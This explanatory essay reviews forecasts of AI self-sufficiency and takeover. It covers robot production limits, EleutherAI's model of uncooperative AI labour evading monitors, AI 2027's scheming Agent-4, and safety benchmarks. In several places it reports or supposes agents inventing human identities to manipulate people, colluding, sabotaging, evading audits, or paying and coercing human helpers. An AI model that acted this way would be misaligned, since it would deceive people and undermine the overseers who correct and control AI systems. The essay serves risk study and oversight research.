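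Much of the gap between Cotra and Lee comes from their views of robots. Cotra thinks the humanoid robots already on sale are not very useful mainly because their control software is poor. If so, better AI could quickly make existing designs valuable. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object with the right force. This is harder for a robot than dancing, which looks more difficult but is fairly easy. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack the sensors to record what a hand feels, so they have little data for training robots. She also gave the usual reply that self-driving cars make up for weaker cameras with radar and lasers, and similar substitutes might work for robot hands.

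Lee's stronger argument is about reliability. Six years earlier, he had visited Starship and written that its delivery robots, simple boxes on wheels, seemed about to appear everywhere. The robots worked well and needed no hardware breakthrough, but they still aren't widespread. He suspects that repairs, human support and thin profit margins held them back. Self-driving software likewise handled 99 per cent of cases years before anyone could predict when it would handle 99.99 per cent.

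*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, helps to test both positions. It estimates that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. But most of these robots could do little useful work, and buyers mainly wanted them for research or marketing, so the trend may not last.

Denain and Rivière then suppose that demand surges at the end of 2027 because robots have become able to do most manual work. They consider making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. The tightest constraint is precision gearboxes. The current supply would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry used the gearboxes. Hands as complex as those of Tesla's Optimus robot could triple the number of gearboxes each robot needs,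 which may reduce the number of robots that can be built.

Lee expects that going from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion robots will take 10 to 20 years. Making 100 million would take that long at a constant 5 to 10 million a year, but less than five years if output began at 5 million a year and doubled annually. On manufacturing speed alone, Cotra's forecast is therefore not absurd, provided that useful robots arrive soon.

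But the number of robots at work also depends on how long they last. If nobody repairs a broken robot, the fleet eventually settles at:

robots in service = robots made per year × working life in years

| Working life | Robots in service, at 10 million made per year |
|---|---|
| One week | about 190,000 |
| One year | 10 million |
| Ten years | 100 million |

Lee's example of a bad robot is one that goes back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. If the world made 10 million of these a year, it would have fewer at work at any one time than many countries have farmers. The number of working robots depends on how long they last as well as on the production figures that dominate the news, so Lee is right to ask about both.

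Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories, and they leave out robots that build robots, which would speed up production later. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas and 40,000 to 120,000 workers to run them. Whichever forecast is right, human workers would have to build the first few million humanoids.

### Know-how, profit and the last 1 per cent

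Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. His reason is that thousands of people in Taiwan know things about particular machines that nobody has written down, such as which setting prevents which fault. AIs would face the same problem if they had to run the plants without those people.

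Cotra answered that companies will have trained AI systems on much of that knowledge by then, because automating a scarce expert's work is profitable, and that more generally intelligent AIs could also do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee's thought experiment is weaker against Cotra's position than it first appears, because it removes the experts before anyone has learned from them, while her forecast allows ten years of working alongside them. Still, trial and error in a chip plant uses up expensive machines and months of production, and AIs that had just lost all human help might not have much of either to spare.

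They also disagreed about how profitable it would be to automate chip plants. Lee doubted that replacing a plant's staff would do much more than save their salaries, since machines already do most of the routine work and people mostly step in when something breaks. Collier pointed out that efforts to build chip plants in America run short of trained workers. Cotra added that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC is not expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects for AI chips, so the benefit would be more plants rather than cheaper ones. Lee accepted that more plants would be very profitable, but suspected that the shortage is of expertise, which robots would not supply.

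The profit argument weakens further up the supply chain. A company might spend billions to automate a chip plant, but would have less reason to do the same for an obscure chemical supplier with 40 employees. Cotra expects general-purpose robotics to solve this problem. Training on a very broad range of text taught AI to write essays and answer history questions without a separate effort for each, and she expects physical work to follow a similar course. Lee expects companies to buy specialised machines that do 95 to 99 per cent of a job and keep a person for the rest, since that is often cheaper than a humanoid that can do everything. If he is right, output could grow enormously without the AI population ever becoming self-sufficient.

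Cotra also sees a route that avoids most of the chain. Very intelligent AIs might direct people and robots in laboratory research until they had small self-copying machines that resemble living cells. Lee accepts that enough clever AIs would probably find something like this, but thinks it might take them decades. This disagreement explains part of the difference between their forecasts, and data on gearboxes can't settle it.

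### What would change their minds

Cotra said she would track the quality of robot hands and the number of humanoid robots made over the next two or three years. If general-purpose robot software stagnated, she would expect the robot route to take longer. She would also track how much of the work at TSMC and in power production is done by machines of any kind.

Lee would especially watch how many humanoid robots there are, what they cost and how easily they can be repaired. If specialised robots spread while humanoids stay rare, he would conclude that people remain essential for the last part of the work. If humanoids became cheap and reliable, he would move towards her view even if their hands were clumsy, because factories could fit bigger knobs that they could turn.

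The evidence since June is thin. *Tesla and Amazon are building the workforce a 1921 play imagined* (Alexander, 2026) reports that Tesla's Optimus was in early production by November. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, expects AIs to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027. Neither the production report nor the forecast shows how often the robots break down, which is the figure Lee most needs.

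### The higher threshold: supremacy in production

*Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, April 2026) divides the move away from human labour into three stages and applies them to both AI research and AI production. Production covers everything that goes into making and running AI systems, from chips to power plants. A sector reaches the first stage, adequacy, when AIs can produce anything at all in it without people. It reaches the second, parity, when removing the AIs would slow it more than removing the people would. It reaches the third, supremacy, when removing the people would increase output.

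Suppose that people and AIs together produce 100 units at each stage:

| Stage | AIs without people | People without AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 90 |
| Adequacy | 3 | 60 |
| Parity | 40 | 35 |
| Supremacy | 105 | 5 |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how AI can become indispensable to people long before it can manage without them. Cotra's own example is farming, where giving up modern machines might cut harvests by well over 90 per cent, while removing the people would cut them by 100 per cent.

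Adequacy in production is slightly weaker than bare self-sufficiency. If 10 per cent of chips fail each year and the AIs can replace only 3 per cent, they are producing some chips, but their population is still shrinking. Parity is well beyond self-sufficiency, because the AIs would be outproducing a human industry that can replace its own chips.

That makes two of Cotra's forecasts hard to reconcile. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) gives her median for production parity as mid-2032, two and a half years after her median for research parity. In June she still gave self-sufficiency, the easier milestone, a 50 per cent chance within ten years, which points to 2036. She has warned that changing the definition of powerful AI can double or triple a forecaster's median, and her own forecasts seem to be an example. The Redwood post's own forecast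 is late 2034 for a similar milestone that also requires AIs to be better than people at winning wars.

Cotra describes supremacy in production as "well past the point of barely self-sufficient AI". She thinks AIs that had mastered every skill in the chain would also beat people at any physical contest with an objective result, such as mining ore or blowing something up. Every country would rely entirely on an automated military, and AIs that wanted to take over could do so trivially.

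The last step assumes that governments would have handed over their forces, which production figures can't show. That is a political choice, and Steckler's account of military procurement is a reason to doubt that it would happen as fast as factories changed. But a country that kept human soldiers would be facing an industry that works better without people, so keeping them might not protect it for long. Production supremacy is fairly convincing as a date by which it is too late to act, but it is a poor date to plan around because the point of no return could have passed years earlier.

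### Control while people still do the work

Cotra accepts that AIs could take over and keep robust control while people still did essential physical work. Steckler notes that an AI could get its own weapons by persuading people to manufacture them. In the *Asterisk* debate, both speakers considered an extreme version, in which an AI made all the high-level decisions and workers wore cameras and took instructions through earpieces. Lee thought this would be technically possible a decade or more before robots could replace the workers, though he hoped people would refuse.

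The fewer people the AIs need, the more easily they could pay or coerce enough of them. Suppose a group of agents earned $300 million a year from fraud, in line with METR's estimate of hundreds of millions. It could pay 3,000 helpers $100,000 each, but 10 million helpers only $30 each. Cotra argues similarly that once the AIs need only thousands or hundreds of people, a small group of threatened people or willing defectors could be enough. Lee doubts that the number will fall so far, given how many places need somebody on site.

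Even tens of millions of workers might not be much of an obstacle, though, because they already keep the AI population running in return for wages, and nobody has to bribe or threaten them. An AI that controlled the companies at the top of the supply chain could leave those arrangements in place, and a miner in Chile might never learn that anything had changed. People's labour gives them power over AIs only if they know they should withhold it and can do so together. Where they work also matters, because a strike at the power stations would stop the computers within days, while a strike at the quartz mines might take years to have any effect.

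Some evidence suggests that agents will deceive people to get help. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes agents in a UK AI Security Institute test that invented human identities and used them to manipulate people, and agents on the German wiki that posed as one of its administrators. These were small deceptions to complete a task, far short of running a mining company under a false name, but they involve the same basic skill.

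AI systems could also take control of armed forces before they control factories. Cotra points out in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) that if the AI systems running two rival militaries both escaped human control, they might cooperate against both governments, even if their goals differed. This could happen while people were still repairing the power lines.

### Self-sufficient and still stoppable

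The definition of self-sufficiency assumes that everyone has died, so it leaves out human opposition. A real AI population would have to run its industry while people tried to shut it down. If it relied on one plant for its chips or one firm's machines for its power stations, people could destroy that plant or stop those machines. The 32 chokepoints in Globaia's atlas would be weaknesses for whoever ran the chain.

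In her forecasts for the end of 2026, also on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gave self-sufficient AI a 2.5 per cent chance and unrecoverable loss of control a 0.5 per cent chance. The second would require AIs that no person or organisation controls and that could withstand even a highly coordinated effort by the US military to destroy or recapture them. By these numbers, at most one in five of the futures with self-sufficient AI would also include unrecoverable loss of control by the end of the year. Part of the gap is about propensity, since a self-sufficient population might still follow instructions. The rest is about capability, since a population that can keep its infrastructure running might not be able to defend it.

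### The takeover that it does bound

The need for self-sufficiency limits one kind of takeover, in which AIs deliberately kill everyone and intend to carry on afterwards. They would need the whole chain, or enough spare chips and robots to finish building it before the existing ones failed. This partly supports the physicist Kaveh's objection in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026). He argues that stories of AI-caused extinction skip over the physical work, and that hauling enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation would take a long time. The figures on robots and gearboxes support his claim about extinction by 2030.

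He is less convincing when he adds that nobody could prepare such an operation without being noticed. Companies would have their own reasons to build automated mines, chip plants and robot factories, and people would haul the material themselves, so people might see the preparations and mistake them for ordinary economic growth.

The limit also assumes that the AIs want to survive and have judged their situation correctly. Agents that didn't care about their own future, or that overestimated their robots, could kill everyone and then fail to keep themselves running. Such misjudgments are plausible, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist.

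## A model of the tipping point: the EleutherAI forecast

AIs may do most of the work of designing and training new AIs long before they could run mines and power stations without people. People would then need AIs to help them check other AIs. In 2026 EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, published a mathematical model of whether this arrangement would last. The model divides the AI labour that builds future AI into cooperative labour, which makes future systems easier to oversee and correct, and uncooperative labour, which makes this harder. The uncooperative share is uncooperative labour as a fraction of the total.

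In the central case, the uncooperative share rises from 5 per cent to about 25 per cent and settles there. If uncooperative labour spreads just 3 to 4 per cent more effectively, it eventually fills the whole pool, which EleutherAI calls a full takeover. "Takeover" has a narrower meaning here than in earlier sections because the model leaves out money, weapons and governments. The model estimates how an AI population's propensity might change from one generation to the next, which a test of one generation can't measure.

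### How the model works

Each generation of AI inherits a lot from the one before, because developers reuse training data, tools and methods. Each pool therefore tends to produce more of its own kind of labour. Human developers and cooperative AIs also produce some uncooperative labour by accident, for example by setting up a training exercise that rewards cheating. EleutherAI calls this leakage. The model includes no leakage in the other direction, on the assumption that mistakes rarely make a system more cooperative.

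People and cooperative AIs also build monitors, audits and corrections, but they have to document a problem before they can fix it. Meanwhile, new ways to fail keep appearing, partly because larger and more independent systems are harder to check and partly because uncooperative AIs work out how to evade the monitors.

One unit of time in the model is the time AI labour takes to grow 2.72-fold, which is about seven months if it doubles every five months, as EleutherAI estimates. The model weights labour by its effect on progress. At the start, people contribute five times as much as AIs. At parity, when the two contribute equally, removing the AIs would halve the speed of AI development.

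| Symbol | Meaning | Central value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| *u* | Uncooperative share of AI labour | 0.05 |
| *c* | Cooperative share, 1 − *u* | 0.95 |
| *h* | Human labour divided by AI labour | 5 |
| *b* | Problems that people have documented but not fixed | 0.44 |
| *s* | Problems that people have fixed | 0.56 |
| *w* | Ways to fail that the monitors miss | 1 |
| *k* | Leakage | 0.062 |
| *r* | How well uncooperative labour reproduces, compared with cooperative labour | 1 |
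| *ρ* | Speed of fixing documented problems | 1.27 |
| *γ* | Speed at which new systems replace old ones | 1.75 |
| *δ* | Fraction of caught work that people discard instead of correcting | 0.7 |
| *m* | Productivity of monitoring | about 1 |
| *a* | Advantage of evasion over monitoring | 2 |
| *n* | New ways to fail that come with growth itself | about 1 |

The full model gives people and AIs separate values for leakage and for skill at monitoring. The central case sets them equal, which allows a shorter version of the equations:

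leakage: *L* = *k* × (*c* + *h*)

uncooperative work before repairs: *G* = *L* + *r* × *u*

fraction of problems fixed: *f* = *s* ÷ (*b* + *s* + *w*)

new uncooperative labour: *U* = (1 − *f*) × *G*

all new labour: *T* = *c* + *h* + *r* × *u* − *δ* × *f* × *G*

New cooperative labour is *T* − *U*, and includes work that people caught and corrected. In each unit of time, the quantities change as follows:

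change in *u* = *γ* × (*U* ÷ *T* − *u*)

change in *h* = −*h*

change in *b* = *m* × (*c* + *h*) ÷ *T* − *ρ* × *b* − *b*

change in *s* = *ρ* × *b* − *s*

change in *w* = *n* + *a* × *m* × *u* ÷ *T* − *w*

The first equation matters most. It moves the uncooperative share of existing labour towards the uncooperative share of new labour, so the share rises whenever new labour is less cooperative. Each of the other four equations ends by subtracting the quantity it tracks, because that quantity is measured relative to AI labour and shrinks as AI labour grows.

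With the starting values, *f* is 0.56 ÷ 2 = 0.28. Leakage is 0.062 × 5.95 = 0.369, and adding the 0.05 that reproduces itself makes *G* 0.419. Repairs remove 28 per cent of that, leaving *U* at 0.302. *T* is 5.918, so the uncooperative share of new labour is 0.302 ÷ 5.918, or about 5.1 per cent. Over a tenth of a unit, or about three weeks, the overall uncooperative share rises by 0.1 × 1.75 × (0.051 − 0.050), from 5 to 5.02 per cent. Human labour falls from 5 to 4.5 times AI labour, and *w* rises from 1 to about 1.002.

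The share hardly moves because EleutherAI chose the leakage rate to keep it roughly stable today. Repeating the calculation with less human labour, and everything else the same, gives a different result:

| Human labour divided by AI labour | Leakage | Uncooperative work that reproduces itself | Uncooperative part of new labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (start) | 0.369 | 0.05 | 5.1% |
| 1 (parity) | 0.121 | 0.05 | 6.3% |
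| 0 (human labour negligible) | 0.059 | 0.05 | 8.0% |

People and cooperative AIs leak at the same rate, so replacing one with the other makes no difference in itself. But human labour had been diluting the uncooperative work that reproduces itself. As that dilution ends, the uncooperative share of the work starts to rise, even though no individual system has become worse.

### A tipping point without a handover

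A larger uncooperative share means that fewer AIs are improving the monitors and more are evading them. People then find and fix a smaller fraction of the problems, which lets the share grow further. In the central case this feedback is not quite strong enough to run away. The next table solves the equations for a time when human labour no longer matters and monitoring has had time to adjust:

| Existing uncooperative share | Share of new labour, central case | Share of new labour if uncooperative work spreads 4% better |
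|---|---|---|
| 15% | 16.3% | 16.7% |
| 25% | 25.0% | 25.7% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 50.1% |

In the central case, the share rises from 15 per cent, stops at 25 and would fall slowly from 50. With a 4 per cent advantage, it keeps rising at all three levels. Less than one percentage point separates the two outcomes at 50 per cent, which is why a small change in one parameter has a large effect on the final result.

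That effect would take a very long time to appear. With a 4 per cent advantage, the modelled share takes more than 100 units of time to rise from 25 to 50 per cent. That is about 60 years at the central growth rate, and AI labour would have to grow by a factor of more than 10⁴⁰ in that time, which is physically impossible. A much larger advantage would take effect sooner. But near the tipping point, a future that settles at 25 per cent and one that ends in full takeover would look almost the same for decades. It matters more that the share in the central case is already two and a half times the 10 per cent threshold above which EleutherAI calls a future high-risk.

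EleutherAI describes that line as somewhat arbitrary. One reason to draw it low is that the model becomes less reliable as the uncooperative share grows. A large uncooperative pool might attack the cooperative one openly, or people might react by moving money from expansion to safety, and the equations include neither possibility.

On the central path, AI labour reaches parity with human labour after about a year. The uncooperative share passes 10 per cent about 1.4 years after that, and 20 per cent more than five years after parity. EleutherAI also drew the uncertain parameters at random from plausible ranges and ran the model many times. About 65 per cent of these runs ended above the 10 per cent line. Those that ended above 20 per cent usually got there faster than the central path:

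| Runs that end above 20% | When the share passes 20% |
|---|---|
| Fastest tenth | around parity |
| Fastest quarter | within about five months of parity |
| Median | about 1.4 years after parity |
| Slowest quarter | more than three years after parity |

In the model, people hand over work gradually, and whether they keep control depends on how well monitoring and repair keep up throughout. No single date, including parity, is a turning point. This fits Kokotajlo's remark that the point of no return would probably be an extended period. However, the transition is smooth partly because the model's parameters stay fixed during a run, and a sudden jump in leakage would make control fail abruptly.

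### Why a clean record doesn't prove safety

People can measure only the misbehaviour they notice, so the measured share is the true share multiplied by the fraction they notice. In the central case, that is 5 per cent × 0.5 = 2.5 per cent. A true share of 10 per cent, of which people notice a quarter, would give the same result.

Still, a sudden change would be hard to hide. Suppose monitors notice only 10 per cent of misbehaviour and the uncooperative share jumps from 5 to 50 per cent. The observed rate rises from 0.5 to 5 per cent, because the newly uncooperative AIs have not yet had time to get better at evading detection. The rate may fall again later, but the record would still show the rise. Gradual change is more dangerous, because evasion can improve as fast as misbehaviour grows.

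EleutherAI tested a simple rule on 900 simulated futures by checking whether observed misbehaviour was above today's level when AI labour equalled human labour. Overall, 35 per cent of the futures stayed below the 10 per cent line. The share was 60 per cent among futures where observed misbehaviour had not risen, and 29 per cent among the rest. The same check separated the futures better when AI labour reached five times human labour, with 79 per cent staying below the line if observed misbehaviour had not risen and 22 per cent if it had.

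By these figures, only about a fifth of the futures show a reassuring rate of observed misbehaviour at parity, and four in ten of those still end badly. Every good future in the simulations had a bad counterpart whose observed rate stayed within two percentage points of its own indefinitely. The observed rate can therefore justify alarm but gives little reason for confidence.

### How much data the estimates rest on

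David Johnston, the model's main author, has said that he does not put much weight on its outputs as predictions. The evidence for the parameters explains why:

| Parameter | Basis for the estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Observed misbehaviour, 2.5% | OpenAI's monitors flagged deception in 1.6 to 4.8% of traffic, depending on the model. Google DeepMind found sabotage in 2 to 3% of simulated tasks | The sabotage rate fell to fractions of a per cent in more natural scenarios |
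| Fraction observed, 50% | Monitors caught 30 to 90% of hidden side tasks in experiments. Organisations detect about 43% of their own security breaches | Neither measures misbehaviour during AI development |
| Speed of repair, 1.27 | Misbehaviour scores on Anthropic's audits halve about every four months | A score is not a rate, and models may learn to recognise an audit |
| Leakage, 0.062 | The value that keeps today's share roughly stable | AIs may leak at a different rate from people |
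| Advantage of evasion, 2 | Judgement | EleutherAI has no strong reason to rule out 10 |
| Relative reproduction of uncooperative labour, 1 | Theoretical arguments | Almost no data |

The last row is the most serious problem because the result is very sensitive to it. EleutherAI argues that each side can copy the other's best methods, so neither should have a lasting advantage. That is a reasonable starting point, but nobody could defend it to within 4 per cent. Uncooperative AIs might do worse because they have to work in secret, or better because corrupting someone else's training data is cheaper than building a model.

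An even larger uncertainty is whether today's misbehaviour spreads at all. The model assumes that every lie or act of sabotage tends to produce more of the same in later systems. EleutherAI accepts that most current misbehaviour does not spread this way, but expects this to change. If only a tenth of it spread, the uncooperative share would end up at around 1.5 per cent instead of 25 per cent. Readers who doubt that AI misbehaviour will spread therefore have good grounds to reject the main forecast, even if they accept the rest of the model.

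The events of July 2026 suggest that misbehaviour can spread through training and through material that earlier agents leave behind, but they do not show at what rate.

Fluctuating conditions would also worsen the outlook. If a new way of spreading appears now and then and works until somebody blocks it, one bad period could do damage that a good period would not undo. When EleutherAI let leakage and reproduction fluctuate, the share of futures below the 10 per cent line fell from 35 per cent to between 20 and 29 per cent, depending on how large and how extreme the swings were.

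### Defining "uncooperative", and the AI that waits

EleutherAI classes behaviour as uncooperative if a sufficiently mature audit would flag it in retrospect and it tends to produce the same behaviour in later systems. It counts behaviour task by task, so if an AI model misbehaves in 5 per cent of its tasks, only those tasks count towards the uncooperative share.

The definition relies on audits that nobody has yet built. EleutherAI proposes to keep applying new audits to old models. Suppose an audit flags 2.5 per cent of a model's tasks when the model is released, and later audits of the same model and tasks flag 4, then 4.8, then 4.9 per cent. The true rate is probably about 5 per cent, so the first audit caught about half the cases. Anthropic's published audits fit the first part of this pattern, since newer versions of the audit tend to give the same model a worse score. But they also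 used different AI judges, so some of the increase may come from stricter marking or false alarms.

Counting tasks works poorly for an AI that behaves well almost all the time while watching for a rare chance to gain power unnoticed. Johnston calls such systems patient defectors. He accepts that they could defeat a warning system if they grew in number undetected, but argues that they would struggle while cooperative AIs greatly outnumbered them. If they could sabotage only one in 50 pieces of safety research, the other 49 might still expose them. Cooperative AIs looking for weaknesses would also probably find any method of spreading first, because they could put far more work into the search.

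He presents these replies as plausible, not proven, and they apply better to research than to security. Many teams can repeat an important experiment, but a single agent that controls a company's passwords may need only one opportunity. In the hospital simulation, too, colluders could do the most harm when one of them controlled the supplies. A low share of uncooperative tasks would be reassuring only if those tasks were not concentrated in such positions.

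### Could an early warning system work?

Johnston thinks the general approach is feasible, even though he distrusts its current numbers. He proposes keeping AI development in a safe state, in which cooperative labour dominates and audits are still reliable, rather than rescuing it from a bad one. He describes three zones. In the green zone, risk is low and there is room for error. In the orange zone, the measurements still work, but developers have to act to return to green. In the red zone, the measurements may no longer be trustworthy, so there is no guarantee that they will show development has entered it.

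The proposal is more modest than detecting any AI plot, which makes it more believable. But it requires an independent reason to think that development starts in the green zone, and people must be able to measure and respond faster than the situation can deteriorate. Retrospective audits produce their results late, and in the fastest tenth of the failures the share passes 20 per cent about a year after the start. Letting only older, better-understood models work on building new ones would give people more time, but it would also slow development.

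EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, a shorter guide to the model, recommends that companies preserve old AI models, audits and records of how they used each AI model. Otherwise, nobody will be able to repeat the tests. Preserving them would be useful even if the equations turned out to be wrong.

The model also allows a comparison of possible remedies. Changing one parameter at a time, any of the following would bring the central path below 10 per cent:

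| Change | Size needed |
|---|---|
| Less leakage from AIs | about half the central estimate |
| Slower reproduction of uncooperative labour | at least 30% slower than cooperative labour |
| More monitoring | about 3 times as much |
| Faster repair | about 6 times as fast |

The first two depend mostly on how the world turns out, and the last two on what people choose to spend. Monitoring helps more than repair because people can't fix problems they haven't found. Even extremely fast repair would only lower the uncooperative share to about 8 per cent. EleutherAI concludes that investment in safety should be roughly three times as high. That multiple is only as well supported as the parameters behind it, but the case for finding more problems before trying to fix them faster doesn't depend on the exact value of any parameter.

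### AI 2027: the same failure with a sudden jump

*AI 2027* describes a more specific scenario, in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, is running 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4 by September 2027, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. Training has rewarded Agent-4 for succeeding at tasks and appearing honest, and it has acquired goals that its developers did not intend. Agent-4 does not try to escape. OpenBrain will let it design its successor as long as it looks trustworthy, and Agent-4 plans to make that successor loyal to itself. In one ending, OpenBrain races ahead and AI kills everyone. In the other, OpenBrain returns to systems that people can monitor more easily, and a small human committee gains control of a superintelligence.

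Agent-4's plan is a clear example of uncooperative labour in EleutherAI's sense. Leakage stays constant in EleutherAI's model but rises sharply in *AI 2027* when Agent-4 appears. To represent that jump, EleutherAI raised leakage from AIs to 0.9, so that most attempts to build cooperative AI fail. Monitoring and repair then each had to improve 30-fold to hold the uncooperative share to just over 10 per cent. EleutherAI chose 0.9 itself, and small changes to it would alter the result considerably. EleutherAI thinks leakage varies too little in its own model and too much in *AI 2027*.

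The scenario gives dates, which is an advantage in a forecast. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had been about 65 per cent as fast as the project's writers had predicted. By November the writers had changed their minds. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used an estimate by METR to calculate that AI was speeding up AI research by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a speed-up by November. They all now expect an AI in 2027 that can replace a company's human researchers, unless developers deliberately slow down.

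That is a warning for anyone who relies on a formal model of AI progress, including EleutherAI's. The model measures time in doublings of AI labour, which appears to make the speed of progress irrelevant, since a faster takeoff passes through the same stages in less time. But the estimated repair rate depends on calendar time. EleutherAI divided the five months AI labour takes to double by the roughly four months a known problem takes to halve. If AI labour began doubling every two and a half months and repairs did not speed up, the repair rate would halve to about 0.63. In the model, repair slower than the central rate leads to full takeover. AI might also speed up repairs, so the result depends on which speeds up more.

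### Expert judgement

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI with human feedback, gave the most prominent recent forecast of AI takeover in a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he sees a high risk of takeover within three years, and puts it at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. By takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals make the important decisions on Earth, and that a person could no more stop them than stop the US military.

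A week later, in an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and significantly higher if developers take no precautions that slow them down. He also gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path. The one-year and three-year risk forecasts are compatible. A constant risk that reached 50 per cent in three years would be about 21 per cent a year, but he expects much of the risk to come after the first year, and the 50 per cent forecast assumes that nobody slows down.

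Christiano takes account of things that EleutherAI leaves out. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano worries poor security would let a rival steal the best models or methods, so a company that slowed down for safety would lose its lead. Recent mathematical results by AI also helped change his mind. He recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he stressed that he was speaking for himself. His judgement can combine evidence that no current model includes, but other people can't change one of his assumptions and see how the answer changes, as they can with EleutherAI's equations.

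Christiano's 50 per cent and EleutherAI's 65 per cent measure different things. The 65 per cent is the proportion of simulated runs in which uncooperative AIs eventually do more than a tenth of the work of building AI, and it depends on the ranges EleutherAI chose. Many of those runs would not be takeovers by Christiano's definition.

Surveys draw on more people but can go out of date quickly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* notes that its survey closed on 15 July 2026, just before the attack on Hugging Face became known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* collected its answers in May and June. For many questions, it asked forecasters to assume particular rates of AI progress, which helps separate disagreement about how fast AI will advance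 from disagreement about its dangers.

### What would prove the forecasts wrong

EleutherAI's model makes several predictions that people could check without waiting for a disaster. If the effort spent on safety stays constant, the trend in observed misbehaviour should bend upwards as AIs take over development, probably along with evidence that misbehaviour passes from one model to another. If people repeatedly audit an old model on the tasks it originally did, the number of problems found should rise at first and then level off. The forecast would be hard to defend if AIs did most of the development, observed misbehaviour kept falling, and later audits confirmed that little had gone unseen. A sudden failure without a rise and fall in observed misbehaviour would also count against it. If the upward bend never came, defenders could attribute that to a change in safety effort, which is unlikely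 to stay constant.

The dates in *AI 2027* are the easiest part to test. If no AI can replace a company's researchers by the end of 2027, and nobody deliberately slowed development, the scenario was too fast. The arrival of such an AI on time would not confirm the claim that it will plot against its developers. That claim would be wrong if thorough later audits of an AI as capable as Agent-4 found no hidden goals. A decision to slow down would not by itself prove the scenario wrong, since one of its endings includes that decision.

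Christiano's forecast is the hardest to refute. Suppose someone thinks two forecasts of the risk of a takeover in the next year, 10 per cent and 1 per cent, are equally likely to be right. After a year without a takeover, the probability they give the higher forecast should fall only from 50 to about 48 per cent. Three years without one would be stronger evidence. If the forecasts for the whole three years were 50 per cent and 5 per cent, the probability given to the higher one would fall from 50 to about 34 per cent. Even that test applies only if development continues at full speed, and Christiano is urging companies to slow down. The arrival of superintelligence, which he thinks people would probably be unable to control, would test his reasoning better. If it arrived without a slowdown and people could still correct it and switch it off, he would have been wrong about the main danger.

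## Risk reports, benchmarks and law: what official assessments count

Companies deciding whether to release an AI model may consider forecasts such as Christiano's, but they rely more directly on benchmark scores and their own risk reports, and in Europe they also have to comply with the law. Most of these assessments examine one model or one company at a time. Where they mention cooperation between agents, they tend to list it as a danger without measuring it.

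### What safety benchmarks test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets testers compare models. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviews 40 benchmarks that test whether agents behave safely. One of them, AgentHarm, measures how often a single agent carries out harmful tasks for a single malicious user. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 48 to 55 per cent of these tasks when it had access to tools.

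The review sorts the dangers into ten categories, one of which covers risks between agents. It includes collusion, errors that spread from agent to agent, and harmful group behaviour that nobody designed. Li and colleagues stress that tests of single agents cannot predict these. But a hostile population would also do things that fall into other categories:

| What the agents do | Category in the review |
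|---|---|
| Coordinate to get round limits that apply to each of them | Multi-agent risks |
| Use one compromised agent to pass instructions to others | Indirect prompt injection |
| Copy themselves or acquire resources | Autonomy and control risks |
| Plant material in an agent's memory that changes its later behaviour | Memory and state risks |

Separate benchmarks could cover every row and still miss an attack that combines abilities from different rows. The agents that attacked Hugging Face both coordinated and acquired resources, and their coordination helped them find and share login details.

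For this reason, the number of benchmarks in the multi-agent category would be a poor guide to how well anyone has tested for a collective takeover. Li and colleagues also warn that such counts often overstate how deeply a benchmark tests a risk. They found that the field concentrates more on outside threats, such as a malicious user or a poisoned web page, than on threats from the agents themselves, which would include uninstructed collusion.

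Even single-agent benchmarks rank the same models differently. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four benchmarks, which covered harmful requests, hidden instructions and misaligned goals, but not risks between agents. Agreement among the four rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, and unrelated rankings would agree at least that much about 94 per cent of the time. An assessor who wanted to predict a group's behaviour from its members' scores would first have to choose which benchmark to rely on.

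### TakeOverBench and the missing steps

The website TakeOverBench tries to connect benchmarks to takeover. It tracks eight dangerous capabilities from a 2023 paper by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, and links them to four takeover scenarios. In one scenario, AIs in powerful positions collude to take over. The site links this scenario to long-horizon planning, political strategy and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances).

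A single model can have all three. To conclude from a model's scores that takeover by collusion is getting closer, a reader also has to assume that:

- the benchmarks measure the capabilities they stand for;
- capable individuals make a capable group;
- AIs hold powerful positions;
- they are willing to collude;
- people and other AI systems would fail to stop them.

The site warns that some scores may not reflect the capability they are meant to measure. The second assumption can fail because a group may be weaker or stronger than its members' scores suggest. The Kimi-K2 pairs were poor at colluding, while some puzzle-game teams succeeded where lone agents had always failed.

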